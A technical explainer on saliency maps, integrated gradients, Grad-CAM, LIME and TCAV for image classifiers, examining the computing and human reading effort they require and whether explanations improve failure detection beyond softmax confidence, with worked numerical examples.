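# Saliency maps, LIME and TCAV: the manual work they require, and whether a prediction that fits its explanation is more likely to be right

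## What it means to check a prediction against its explanation

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Most current ones are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers why a particular picture got its label. Researchers have therefore built methods to explain a trained classifier's predictions. Three of the best known are saliency maps, LIME and TCAV. Saliency maps score each pixel or region by its importance to the prediction. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) measures how sensitive a class is to a concept, such as stripes, that a person has defined by examples.

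Users often want an explanation so they can decide which predictions to act on. They accept a label if it is based on the relevant part of the image, and set it aside or ask someone to check it if it is based on something irrelevant.

The standard example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a flawed classifier to see whether people would notice the flaw. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the frame, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. For a husky that the classifier mistook for a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow.

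Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a model from trusting a single prediction, and their example is much better evidence about the model than about any single prediction. They showed people a balanced set of ten predictions, eight of them right. The two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without any. All five "wolf" predictions were therefore based on snow, and four of them were correct. A user who rejected every "wolf" prediction based on snow would have rejected four right answers and one wrong one. The explanation gives users an excellent reason to distrust this classifier, but it doesn't help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Ranking predictions so that a user can find the wrong ones without knowing the true labels is called failure detection.

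### Confidence and calibration

A classifier already supplies one ranking for free. For each class $k$ it computes a class score $z_k$, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest $p_k$, and that largest value is the simplest measure of confidence. Some classifiers, such as programs that read chest radiographs, instead give a separate yes or no for each of several findings. For these, the distance between the output and the decision threshold measures confidence.

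Confidence is calibrated when it matches the frequency of correct predictions, so that four in five predictions with confidence 0.8 are right. The usual measure of miscalibration sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across them. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) uses 15 bins. Calibration is separate from ranking, which is how well confidence places correct predictions above wrong ones. A classifier that is right 93% of the time and assigns 0.93 to every prediction is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding errors. Halving every score of a good ranker ruins its calibration but doesn't change the ranking. Failure detection needs only the ranking, so the well-known overconfidence of neural networks does not by itself rule out confidence as an error signal.

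### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

LIME, TCAV and most saliency maps are post-hoc explanations, which a user computes from a trained model without changing it. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) contrasts these with models that are explainable by design. It also distinguishes local explanations, which concern one input, from global ones, which concern the model's overall logic. Saliency maps and LIME are local. A TCAV score describes a whole class, for instance how much the output "zebra" depends on stripes across many pictures, so it cannot by itself show that a particular "zebra" prediction is doubtful. Checking individual predictions also requires relating the concept to each input.

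In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) also distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model used. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person or, in studies with expert annotations, how well it matches the annotation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Under the definition in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), an explanation can be plausible even if it is unfaithful or the model's prediction is wrong. A user who accepts predictions because their explanations look right is assuming that plausible explanations are also faithful and accompany correct predictions.

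### The argument for the check

Spelled out, the bet has four premises.

1. The explanation shows what the model used.
2. Someone or something can tell acceptable evidence from unacceptable evidence.
3. Correct predictions rest on acceptable evidence more often than wrong ones do.
4. The check reveals errors that the model's confidence does not.

Premises 1 and 2 are close to the two conditions that *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sets for "intrinsic" trust: the user understands the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning matches the user's prior idea of how to reason about the task. The paper contrasts this with "extrinsic" trust, such as a patient's trust in a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Premises 3 and 4 call for a similar record for the check itself. Someone has to apply the check to predictions with known labels and count the results, because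 inspecting heat maps can't settle either premise.

Premises 1 and 2 can both hold while premise 3 fails, for example when the model gets right answers from bad evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but according to LIME it relied on words such as "Posting". That word occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class. If LIME's explanation is faithful and "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, a user who rejected every "atheism" prediction based on the word would reject predictions that are nearly always right on posts from the same source.

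*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) calls such a cue spurious, meaning that it goes with the label in the data but doesn't cause it. A model can score well on test data using only that cue. The problem appears under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differ from the data it learned from. The newsgroup classifier's accuracy was 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. Whether premise 3 holds can therefore change with the data, even if the classifier and explanation method stay the same.

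Premise 3 also fails when a classifier gives a wrong answer based on good evidence. In another of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, Google's Inception network labelled a picture of an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", and LIME highlighted the fretboard. They took this as a reason to trust the classifier more, since it was not behaving unreasonably. That seems a fair judgement of the network, but the explanation fails as a check on the prediction, because the evidence is acceptable and the answer is wrong. The network's confidence was more useful here. It gave 0.32 to the electric guitar and 0.24 to the acoustic one, so a user wary of low probabilities would have hesitated to accept the label. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes a medical version that is harder to catch. A confident false alarm comes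 from strong evidence for a disease, and that evidence is in the chest, where the evidence for a true alarm would also be.

A check can also find errors when its explanations are unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. People who used it would get better at spotting errors, even though the highlights would not describe how the model works. In this case, premise 3 is true and premise 1 is false. Showing that a check finds errors therefore doesn't show that its explanations are faithful, or vice versa.

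Premise 4 can fail even when the other three hold. For example, a photograph taken in fog might produce both a scattered saliency map and a low probability. The map would then be informative about error, but a user who sorted predictions by probability would lose nothing by ignoring it. Confidence takes almost no compute and needs no annotation, so whether the labour of explaining predictions improves failure detection depends on this premise. Chapagai and colleagues wrote down premises 3 and 4 as separate hypotheses before running their analysis, which is still uncommon.

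### What agrees with what

Writers on the subject use "agreement" and its synonyms for several different comparisons. The wolf classifier passes some of them and fails others.

Explanation conformity is the match between a predicted class and the evidence or concepts expected for that class. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2020) framed the problem this way in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts*. A person or program has to decide beforehand what a picture of a wolf should contain. Snow is presumably not included, so a prediction of "wolf" based on snow fails the check.

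Other studies measure plausibility by comparing an explanation with an expert's annotation. For example, a radiologist draws a box around a lesion, and software records whether the peak of the saliency map falls inside it. A box around the wolf would exclude the snow, so the classifier would fail this check too. Such a box exists only where an expert has already read the picture, and that expert can supply the label too, so a check for everyday use needs a substitute. Chapagai and colleagues had a second network outline the lungs and heart on each radiograph and measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest. This works without labels, but it is a much coarser standard.

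Explanation agreement is the similarity of two explanations of the same prediction, from two methods or two models. Measuring it doesn't require anyone to define acceptable evidence, so the argument no longer needs premise 2. But two methods can agree perfectly that a prediction relied on the snow. They can also disagree for reasons that have little to do with the prediction. For one of Chapagai and colleagues' networks, the chest concentration of LIME's explanations correlated at only 0.06 to 0.45 with that of Grad-CAM's and SHAP's. Grad-CAM is a kind of saliency map, and SHAP divides a prediction's score among the parts of the input.

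The last way to check a prediction is to compare its explanation with those of earlier, correct predictions. *X-MAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for spam filters. It uses SHAP to measure how much each word and feature of a message contributed to the decision, groups the contributions into topics, and builds an average topic profile from correctly classified messages. A new message labelled as spam becomes suspect when its profile is far from that of correctly identified spam. Building the profile from the classifier's own correct predictions saves a lot of human work, but the profile will include any irrelevant features those predictions relied on. The wolf classifier's correct "wolf" predictions relied on snow, so a husky in snow would match the profile and pass.

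### Scoring a check

Suppose a check gives each of $N$ predictions a score $s_i$, higher for predictions that seem more trustworthy, and accepts those with a score of at least $\tau$. Coverage is the share of predictions it accepts, and selective accuracy is the share of the accepted ones that are correct:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : s_i \ge \tau\}}{N}, \qquad \text{selective accuracy}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : s_i \ge \tau,\ i \text{ correct}\}}{\#\{i : s_i \ge \tau\}}$$

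If the check accepts nothing, selective accuracy is undefined. Some papers report selective risk instead, which is one minus selective accuracy.

Suppose three of five predictions are correct, with scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the other two are wrong, with scores 0.7 and 0.5. Without any check, the accuracy is 3/5.

| Accept scores of at least | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5/5 | 3/5 |
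| 0.6 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| 0.7 | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| 0.8 | 2/5 | 2/2 |

A threshold of 0.7 raises accuracy from 3/5 to 2/3 but discards two of the five predictions. Accuracy is higher at the laxer threshold of 0.6, because raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 discards a correct prediction and keeps a wrong one. Results at a single threshold can be flukes like this, so most studies also report a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold.

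That number is the failure-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. The example has $3 \times 2 = 6$ such pairs. The scores 0.9 and 0.8 are higher than those of both wrong predictions, while 0.6 is higher than 0.5 but lower than 0.7. The correct prediction therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 means that the score is uninformative, and a value well below 0.5 means that wrong predictions tend to score higher. AUROC more often refers to how well a classifier separates its classes, which is a different quantity.

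Many explanation checks produce only a pass or a fail, so the way ties are counted affects the AUROC. If the scores in the example are reduced to "at least 0.7" or "below 0.7", two of the three correct predictions pass and one of the two wrong ones fails. With each tie counted as one half, the AUROC drops to 7/12, about 0.58. A pass-or-fail check can look weak beside a graded confidence score partly because it discards the finer ranking.

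Selective accuracy depends partly on how accurate the classifier was before the check. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) makes this point about the closely related curves of risk against coverage. If two classifiers' errors are equally easy to detect, the more accurate classifier will have the better curve. A selective accuracy of 95% means little unless the reader also knows the accuracy without the check and the share of predictions the check rejected.

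Testing premise 4 requires comparing the explanation check with confidence on the same predictions. One way is to accept the same share of predictions by each method and see which accepted set contains fewer errors. Another is to fit a combined score with and without the explanation and compare the AUROCs on fresh cases. Confidence is a strong baseline. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) count any score meant to separate a classifier's failures from its correct predictions as a candidate for failure detection. They compared methods from four research fields under many kinds of distribution shift, and a simple score from the softmax output performed best overall.

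Gogulapati's experiment illustrates how a signal can be informative, and seem worth adding, without improving error detection. The signal was the distance between a picture's internal features and the average features of correctly classified pictures in the predicted class. This is similar to the profile comparison in X-MAP, but it is not an explanation. On its own, the distance detected errors with an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.923 for maximum softmax probability and 0.924 for a combination of two confidence scores. Adding the distance to that combination lowered its AUROC to 0.881. These results come from one network, trained once on one dataset of small pictures, so the exact figures are weak evidence about other settings.

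## Saliency maps and LIME, and the labour of reading them

Unlike a confidence score, an explanation takes extra computation, and a person then has to judge whether the evidence is acceptable. The computation ranges from one extra pass through the network to about a thousand, but the human work varies much less because saliency maps and LIME both explain one prediction at a time.

### Gradient saliency

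Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a case where importance is easy to read off. If the score for class $c$ were a weighted sum of the pixel values, the size of each weight would measure how much its pixel matters. A neural network's score isn't a weighted sum, but close to any particular picture $x_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights are the derivatives of the score:

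$$S_c(x) \approx w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the class score before the softmax. A colour pixel has three values and therefore three derivatives, and the map shows the largest of them in absolute size:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{\text{colour } r} \left| w_{ij,r} \right|$$

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, gives the derivatives for every pixel in a single backward pass. The map therefore takes very little compute, and it needs no manual annotation.

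The derivative measures how much a small change to the pixel would change the score, which is different from how much the pixel contributed to the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the difference with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so gradient saliency gives no importance to the only input, even though moving that input from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. The same can happen wherever a network's score has levelled off.

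### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids this by collecting derivatives along a whole path. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a picture that stands for the absence of evidence, and the method averages the derivatives at points on the straight line from the baseline to the actual picture:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

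In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average is ½ and the distance is 2, so the input gets an importance of 1, equal to the change in the output. In general, the importances of all the pixels add up to the change in the output, $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

Completeness also lets a program check the arithmetic automatically. A computer can only evaluate the derivative at finitely many points, so the sum is approximate. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring it within 5% of the right total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. If the importances don't add up closely enough, the program uses more points.

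No such check exists for the baseline. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-black image, for which the network's score is close to zero. They warn that a near-zero score isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its "elephant" score is zero, and a map computed from that baseline could show artefacts of the altered photograph. Random noise would also represent an absence of signal, but they suggest black because it may give cleaner-looking edges.

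Because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, a black pixel gets an importance of exactly zero against a black baseline, however much the network relied on it. A reader checking the label "black bear" might see little importance on the darkest fur and wrongly conclude that the network had ignored the bear. Bodria and colleagues point out this bias against dark pixels and describe two fixes. Expected Gradients averages the result over several baselines. XRAI averages a black and a white baseline, then adds up the importances within regions of the picture, which also gives the reader fewer things to look at. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) still listed the choice of baseline as an open research question.

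The theory behind integrated gradients doesn't settle the choice of baseline either. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that their formula is uniquely justified by a set of axioms, such as that two inputs playing identical roles should get equal importance. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove new uniqueness results from different sets of axioms. But these axioms concern how to divide a score once somebody has chosen the baseline.

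Even then, dividing credit between inputs that work together is partly a matter of convention. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline for both is zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that equals 1. Another method switches the inputs on one at a time, averages each input's effect over the possible orders, and gives each half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective, and that their method doesn't address interactions between inputs.

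### Grad-CAM

Pixel-by-pixel maps tend to be speckled and hard to read. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that produces a coarser, smoother map using values from inside the network. It applies to convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. By the last convolutional layer, the patterns are as complex as parts of objects, and the grid still shows roughly where they are.

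Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and $Z$ for the number of positions. Grad-CAM computes the derivative of the class score with respect to every activation and averages over positions, which gives one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the channels with these weights and replaces negative values with zero:

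$$L^c_{ij} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

In a small example with two channels and two positions, the first channel has activations 3 and 0 and a weight of 0.5, and the second has activations 1 and 2 and a weight of −0.4. The weighted sums are $1.5 - 0.4 = 1.1$ at the first position and $0 - 0.8 = -0.8$ at the second. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero because those positions probably belong to other classes in the picture, so the map shows 1.1 and 0. They found that maps without this step sometimes highlighted more than the class in question and located objects less well.

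Computing a Grad-CAM map takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. For the networks in the original paper, the map is a 14 × 14 grid of 196 cells, which software stretches to the size of the picture. A map this coarse can show that a network used the cat and not the sofa, but not whether it used the stripes that distinguish a tiger cat from other cats. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore also multiply the map by a fine-grained gradient map to recover some of the detail.

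Grad-CAM has an advantage for checking predictions because its maps differ by label. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, its "cat" map highlights the cat and its "dog" map highlights the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues compared it with guided backpropagation, which produced detailed maps that were nearly identical for both labels and so couldn't help anyone decide between them.

### LIME

Unlike the three methods above, which need access to the network's derivatives, LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any classifier. For a picture, it proceeds as follows.

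1. A segmentation algorithm cuts the picture into $d$ superpixels, which are patches of adjacent and similar pixels.
2. The program makes $N$ altered copies. For each copy it draws a random string $z$ of $d$ zeros and ones, keeps the superpixels marked 1 and paints over those marked 0 with a plain colour.
3. The classifier processes every copy, and the program records the output $f(z)$ for the class in question.
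4. Each copy gets a weight $\pi(z)$, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original picture.
5. The program fits a linear model $g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_d z_d$ to the recorded outputs. The coefficient $w_j$ is the importance of superpixel $j$.

The fitted model is called the surrogate, and it minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi(z_i)\bigl(f(z_i) - g(z_i)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

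where $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original, $\sigma$ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weights fall off, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated surrogates. Ribeiro and colleagues used $\Omega$ to cap the number of superpixels in an explanation, at ten in their guitar example, and painted the others grey. According to Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, the software now uses each superpixel's mean colour by default, typically makes 1,000 copies, and fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients instead of capping their number.

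An example with two superpixels shows what the surrogate captures and what it misses. The example gives the four possible copies equal weight and leaves out the penalty. In case A, the two superpixels contribute separately to the classifier's output. In case B, the output is high only when both are visible, just as a classifier might give "bicycle" a high score only when both a wheel and a handlebar are visible.

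| Visible superpixels | Output, case A | Surrogate, case A | Output, case B | Surrogate, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| First only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Second only | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

In case A the best fit is $0.1 + 0.6z_1 + 0.2z_2$, which reproduces all four outputs exactly. In case B it is $-0.1 + 0.4z_1 + 0.4z_2$. This surrogate predicts 0.7 for the full picture, where the classifier's output is 0.9, and a negative probability for the blank one. Neither superpixel in case B adds anything without the other, but a reader who sees that both have importance 0.4 will think that each adds something by itself.

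The proximity weights also affect the coefficients. If the blank copy in case B gets almost no weight, because it is the furthest from the original, the coefficients rise from 0.4 to nearly 0.8 each, even though the classifier, the picture and the copies are the same. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists the choice of kernel width among LIME's main weaknesses and finds it especially hard when there are many features.

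The fit can at least be measured, usually with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate accounts for. In case B it is two-thirds, but real surrogates can do worse. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) applied LIME to a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and budgets. With two standard superpixel algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, the average $R^2$ was 0.39 and 0.22. The paper's best segmentation reached 0.57. A reader who gets only a coloured picture can't tell how well the surrogate fits, so showing $R^2$ next to the picture seems an obvious improvement. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested something like it in 2016.

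### Superpixels and paint

Someone has to choose the segmentation, and a poor choice can hide what the reader is looking for. Bodria and colleagues found that, on small pictures, LIME's default settings treated the whole image as one superpixel until the user tuned them.

Telnoff and colleagues give a more worrying case. Many of the scanned documents carry identification codes that differ by document type, and earlier work had found that covering the codes makes classifiers much less accurate. Telnoff and colleagues replaced superpixels with the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with these boxes ranked the code as the most important region in 15. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15. In the other ten its average rank was about 39, so a reader looking at the ten or so brightest patches would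 have missed it. Text recognition is automatic, so this better segmentation takes no human time, but it helps only with pictures that contain text.

Painting over parts of an image is also a problem, because the colour may resemble what it covers or the outline of the painted patch may reveal what was there. Lindl and colleagues show a photograph of a sticking plaster for which LIME failed to rank the plaster first with any of eight ways of choosing the colour. Their own variant, in which a second network fills the gap with realistic background, did rank it first. But when the edges of some rose hips stuck out from under the mask, the second network drew the rose hips back in, until Lindl and colleagues made the mask a few pixels wider. Their variant also takes more computing time and, by their own measurements, is somewhat less stable.

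### The same picture, a different answer

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so running it twice on the same prediction can give two different explanations. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this the most frequent criticism of the method. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the proximity weights to make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise. Gradient saliency, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM aren't random, so they don't have this problem.

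How much LIME's explanations vary between runs depends heavily on the setting. Lindl and colleagues explained each of 100 ordinary photographs ten times, keeping the superpixels fixed, and compared the runs' rankings of the ten most important superpixels. Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical, averaged 0.889, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.88 between pairs of runs. Telnoff and colleagues measured the rank correlation between runs on documents, over all regions, and got much lower values for superpixels.

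| Segmentation of the document | Rank correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 |
| Plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 |
| Text boxes plus a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 |

Lindl and colleagues used quickshift, the default algorithm, so 0.88 and 0.43 look contradictory. The two teams ranked different sets of superpixels, which probably explains part of the gap. Lindl and colleagues left out the unimportant superpixels, whose coefficients are near zero and whose order is mostly noise.

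Telnoff and colleagues attribute the stability of their better segmentations partly to regions that match the structure of a document. This is doubtful, because the grid ignores the content of the page and is still the most stable option, while adding a fine grid to the text boxes makes them less stable than SLIC. The number of regions looks like the main cause, since each estimate is noisier when there are more coefficients to estimate from the same number of copies. Stability also doesn't guarantee a good fit. SLIC is much more stable than Quickshift but has a lower $R^2$.

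Because LIME is unstable, a user's decision to accept or reject a borderline prediction can depend on the run. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable, but only by selecting one of the possible answers and hiding the others. Making more copies helps, and Telnoff and colleagues found that explanations stabilise with far fewer copies when the segmentation is coarse than when it is fine. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's many variants, describes S-LIME, which estimates how many copies a stable explanation needs, and another variant that uses Bayesian regression and can include prior knowledge to stabilise the coefficients. *Green LIME* applies the statistical design of experiments to the problem. A user can also run LIME several times and report the spread, which is the most honest option but multiplies the computation required.

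### Computing time and reading time

| Method | Computation for one explanation |
|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | One backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | One forward pass and part of a backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Usually 20 to 300 gradient computations |
| LIME | Typically 1,000 predictions; 4.4 seconds in Lindl and colleagues' test |
| LIME with realistic filling | The same, plus the filling; 8.7 to 12.6 seconds in the same test |

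In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception network. Lindl and colleagues needed 4.4 seconds for a later version of the network on a modern graphics processor. That is well over a hundred times faster, though the comparison is rough because the hardware and software differ. Computing time is clearly no longer the main obstacle for most uses.

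Human reading hasn't sped up in the same way, and few papers report how long it takes. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to mark words that the classifier shouldn't use in ten LIME explanations of ten words each. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, or about 22 seconds per explanation. At that speed, reading explanations for 10,000 predictions would take 60 hours, while computing them at 4.4 seconds each would take about 12 hours, unattended. Pictures may be quicker or slower to judge than lists of words, so the 60 hours is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

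To learn about a whole class, a person has to read many maps. If a network relies on something irrelevant in 5% of the pictures it labels "wolf", someone who reads ten maps chosen at random has a 40% chance of seeing at least one of these cases ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). Raising the chance to 95% takes 59 maps. For a network with a thousand classes, that is 59,000 maps, or about 350 hours at the crowd workers' pace. The reader also has to recognise the irrelevant evidence on sight.

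That recognition is a second kind of labour, and it can require an expert. Sundararajan and colleagues computed integrated gradients for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The map gave positive importance to the edges of the lesions and negative importance to their interiors, and most people cannot tell whether that is sensible. Maps of more familiar subjects also require judgement. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, the map highlighted pixels on the leaf as well as the insect. Cabbage butterflies do sit on leaves, and Sundararajan and colleagues accept that context may contribute to a prediction, so the reader has to decide how much reliance on context is reasonable.

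Readers disagree about which words to remove. In the crowd-work experiment, a sequence of three rounds removed about 200 words on average. At least half of the workers chose 174 of these, but all of them agreed on only 68. Telnoff and colleagues say they stopped at 60 documents partly because of the cost of manual checking. User studies can test whether this reading leads people to catch errors.

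### Choosing which explanations to read

Ribeiro and colleagues saw the reading problem early and proposed a procedure, SP-LIME, for spending a limited amount of attention well. The user sets a budget $B$, the number of explanations they are willing to read. The program first computes LIME explanations for all $n$ candidate predictions and puts the absolute coefficients in a table $W$, with a row for each prediction and a column for each feature. The overall importance of feature $j$ is

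$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ij}}$$

so features that appear in many explanations count for more. The value of a set $V$ of explanations is the total importance of the features that appear in it at least once:

$$c(V) = \sum_{j} I_j \cdot \mathbb{1}\bigl[W_{ij} > 0 \text{ for some } i \in V\bigr]$$

Finding the best set of size $B$ is computationally intractable in general. A greedy procedure, which repeatedly adds the explanation that increases $c$ the most, always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the best possible value.

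In an invented example, four newsgroup posts have explanations in which every word has coefficient 1. Posts 1 and 3 both have "Posting" and "Host", post 2 has "Posting" and "God", and post 4 has "church" and "Bible". "Posting" appears three times and gets importance $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, "Host" gets $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, and the others get 1 each. With a budget of two posts, the procedure first picks post 1, whose words total 3.15. Post 3 would then add nothing and post 2 would add only 1, so the procedure picks post 4, which adds 2. The reader sees four of the five words after reading half the posts.

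The procedure saved effort in the crd-work experiment. Workers who saw selected explanations removed about 200 words over the three rounds, against 157 for workers who saw random ones. It reduces reading but not computation, because the program has to explain every candidate before choosing. It also favours common features, so it will rarely select an explanation showing a cue that misleads the classifier in one picture out of a thousand. Finally, each column must represent the same feature in every row. The word "Posting" is the same feature in every post, but superpixel 17 can be a patch of sky in one photograph and a paw in the next. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested matching superpixels by colour or other visual properties, but left this to future work.

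Clustering avoids the matching problem by comparing whole maps. Bodria and colleagues mention SpRAy, which starts with maps from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons in proportion to their contributions. SpRAy then groups the maps by spectral clustering, which links similar maps and separates groups with few links between them. A person can look at a few maps from each group instead of all of them. This should work very well for a caption that is always in the same corner of the picture, because the maps will be nearly identical. But snow appears in different places and shapes, so comparing maps position by position may well split the snow maps among several groups.

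SP-LIME and clustering both help a person form a view of the model with much less reading than vetting every prediction would take. Using that view to check new predictions is harder. A program could assign each new map to a known group and flag those in groups that a person has rejected, but as with the wolf classifier, this could discard more right answers than wrong ones. A person also has to decide which groups to reject. They can quickly find and read a group of butterfly maps with bright leaves, but they still have to judge whether a leaf is acceptable evidence for a butterfly.

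## TCAV and the labour of defining concepts

With a saliency map or a LIME explanation, a person looks at the highlighted regions of each picture and works out what they represent. TCAV removes most of that work, but a person must first choose a concept, such as stripes, and collect pictures of it. A program then computes one number for how the concept affects a whole class. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV partly to spare people from interpreting explanations picture by picture. In its experiment with captioned photographs, people reading saliency maps did barely better than chance.

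### From example pictures to a score

The method has seven steps.

1. A person collects pictures that show the concept. Random pictures serve as counterexamples.
2. The program runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one chosen layer.
3. It trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
4. It takes the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept pictures, and scales it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector (CAV).
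5. For each picture of the class under study, it computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations, and takes the dot product with the CAV. The result is the directional derivative, which measures how fast the class score rises as the activations move in the concept's direction.
6. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which this derivative is positive.
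7. The program repeats the procedure with new random pictures and tests whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5.

In symbols, $f_l(x)$ stands for the activations of picture $x$ at layer $l$, $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network up to the score of class $k$, $v$ for the CAV and $X_k$ for the pictures of class $k$:

$$S(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}\bigl(f_l(x)\bigr) \cdot v, \qquad \text{TCAV} = \frac{\#\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}}{\#X_k}$$

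This example uses two activations, though real layers have thousands. Suppose the striped pictures have average activations of (4, 5) and the random pictures (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing by its length of 5 gives a CAV of (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting averages is a shortcut that replaces the trained classifier. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, recommend it for getting a stable CAV with little computation, and cite a measurement that it is about 46 times faster. The program then multiplies this CAV by the gradients for five pictures of zebras.

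| Picture | Gradient of the "zebra" score | Directional derivative | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | Yes |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | Yes |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | Yes |
| 4 | (1, −1) | −0.2 | No |
| 5 | (2, 0) | 1.2 | Yes |

Four of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 4/5. The size of a derivative doesn't affect the score, so picture 3 counts as much as picture 5, although its derivative is only a sixth as large.

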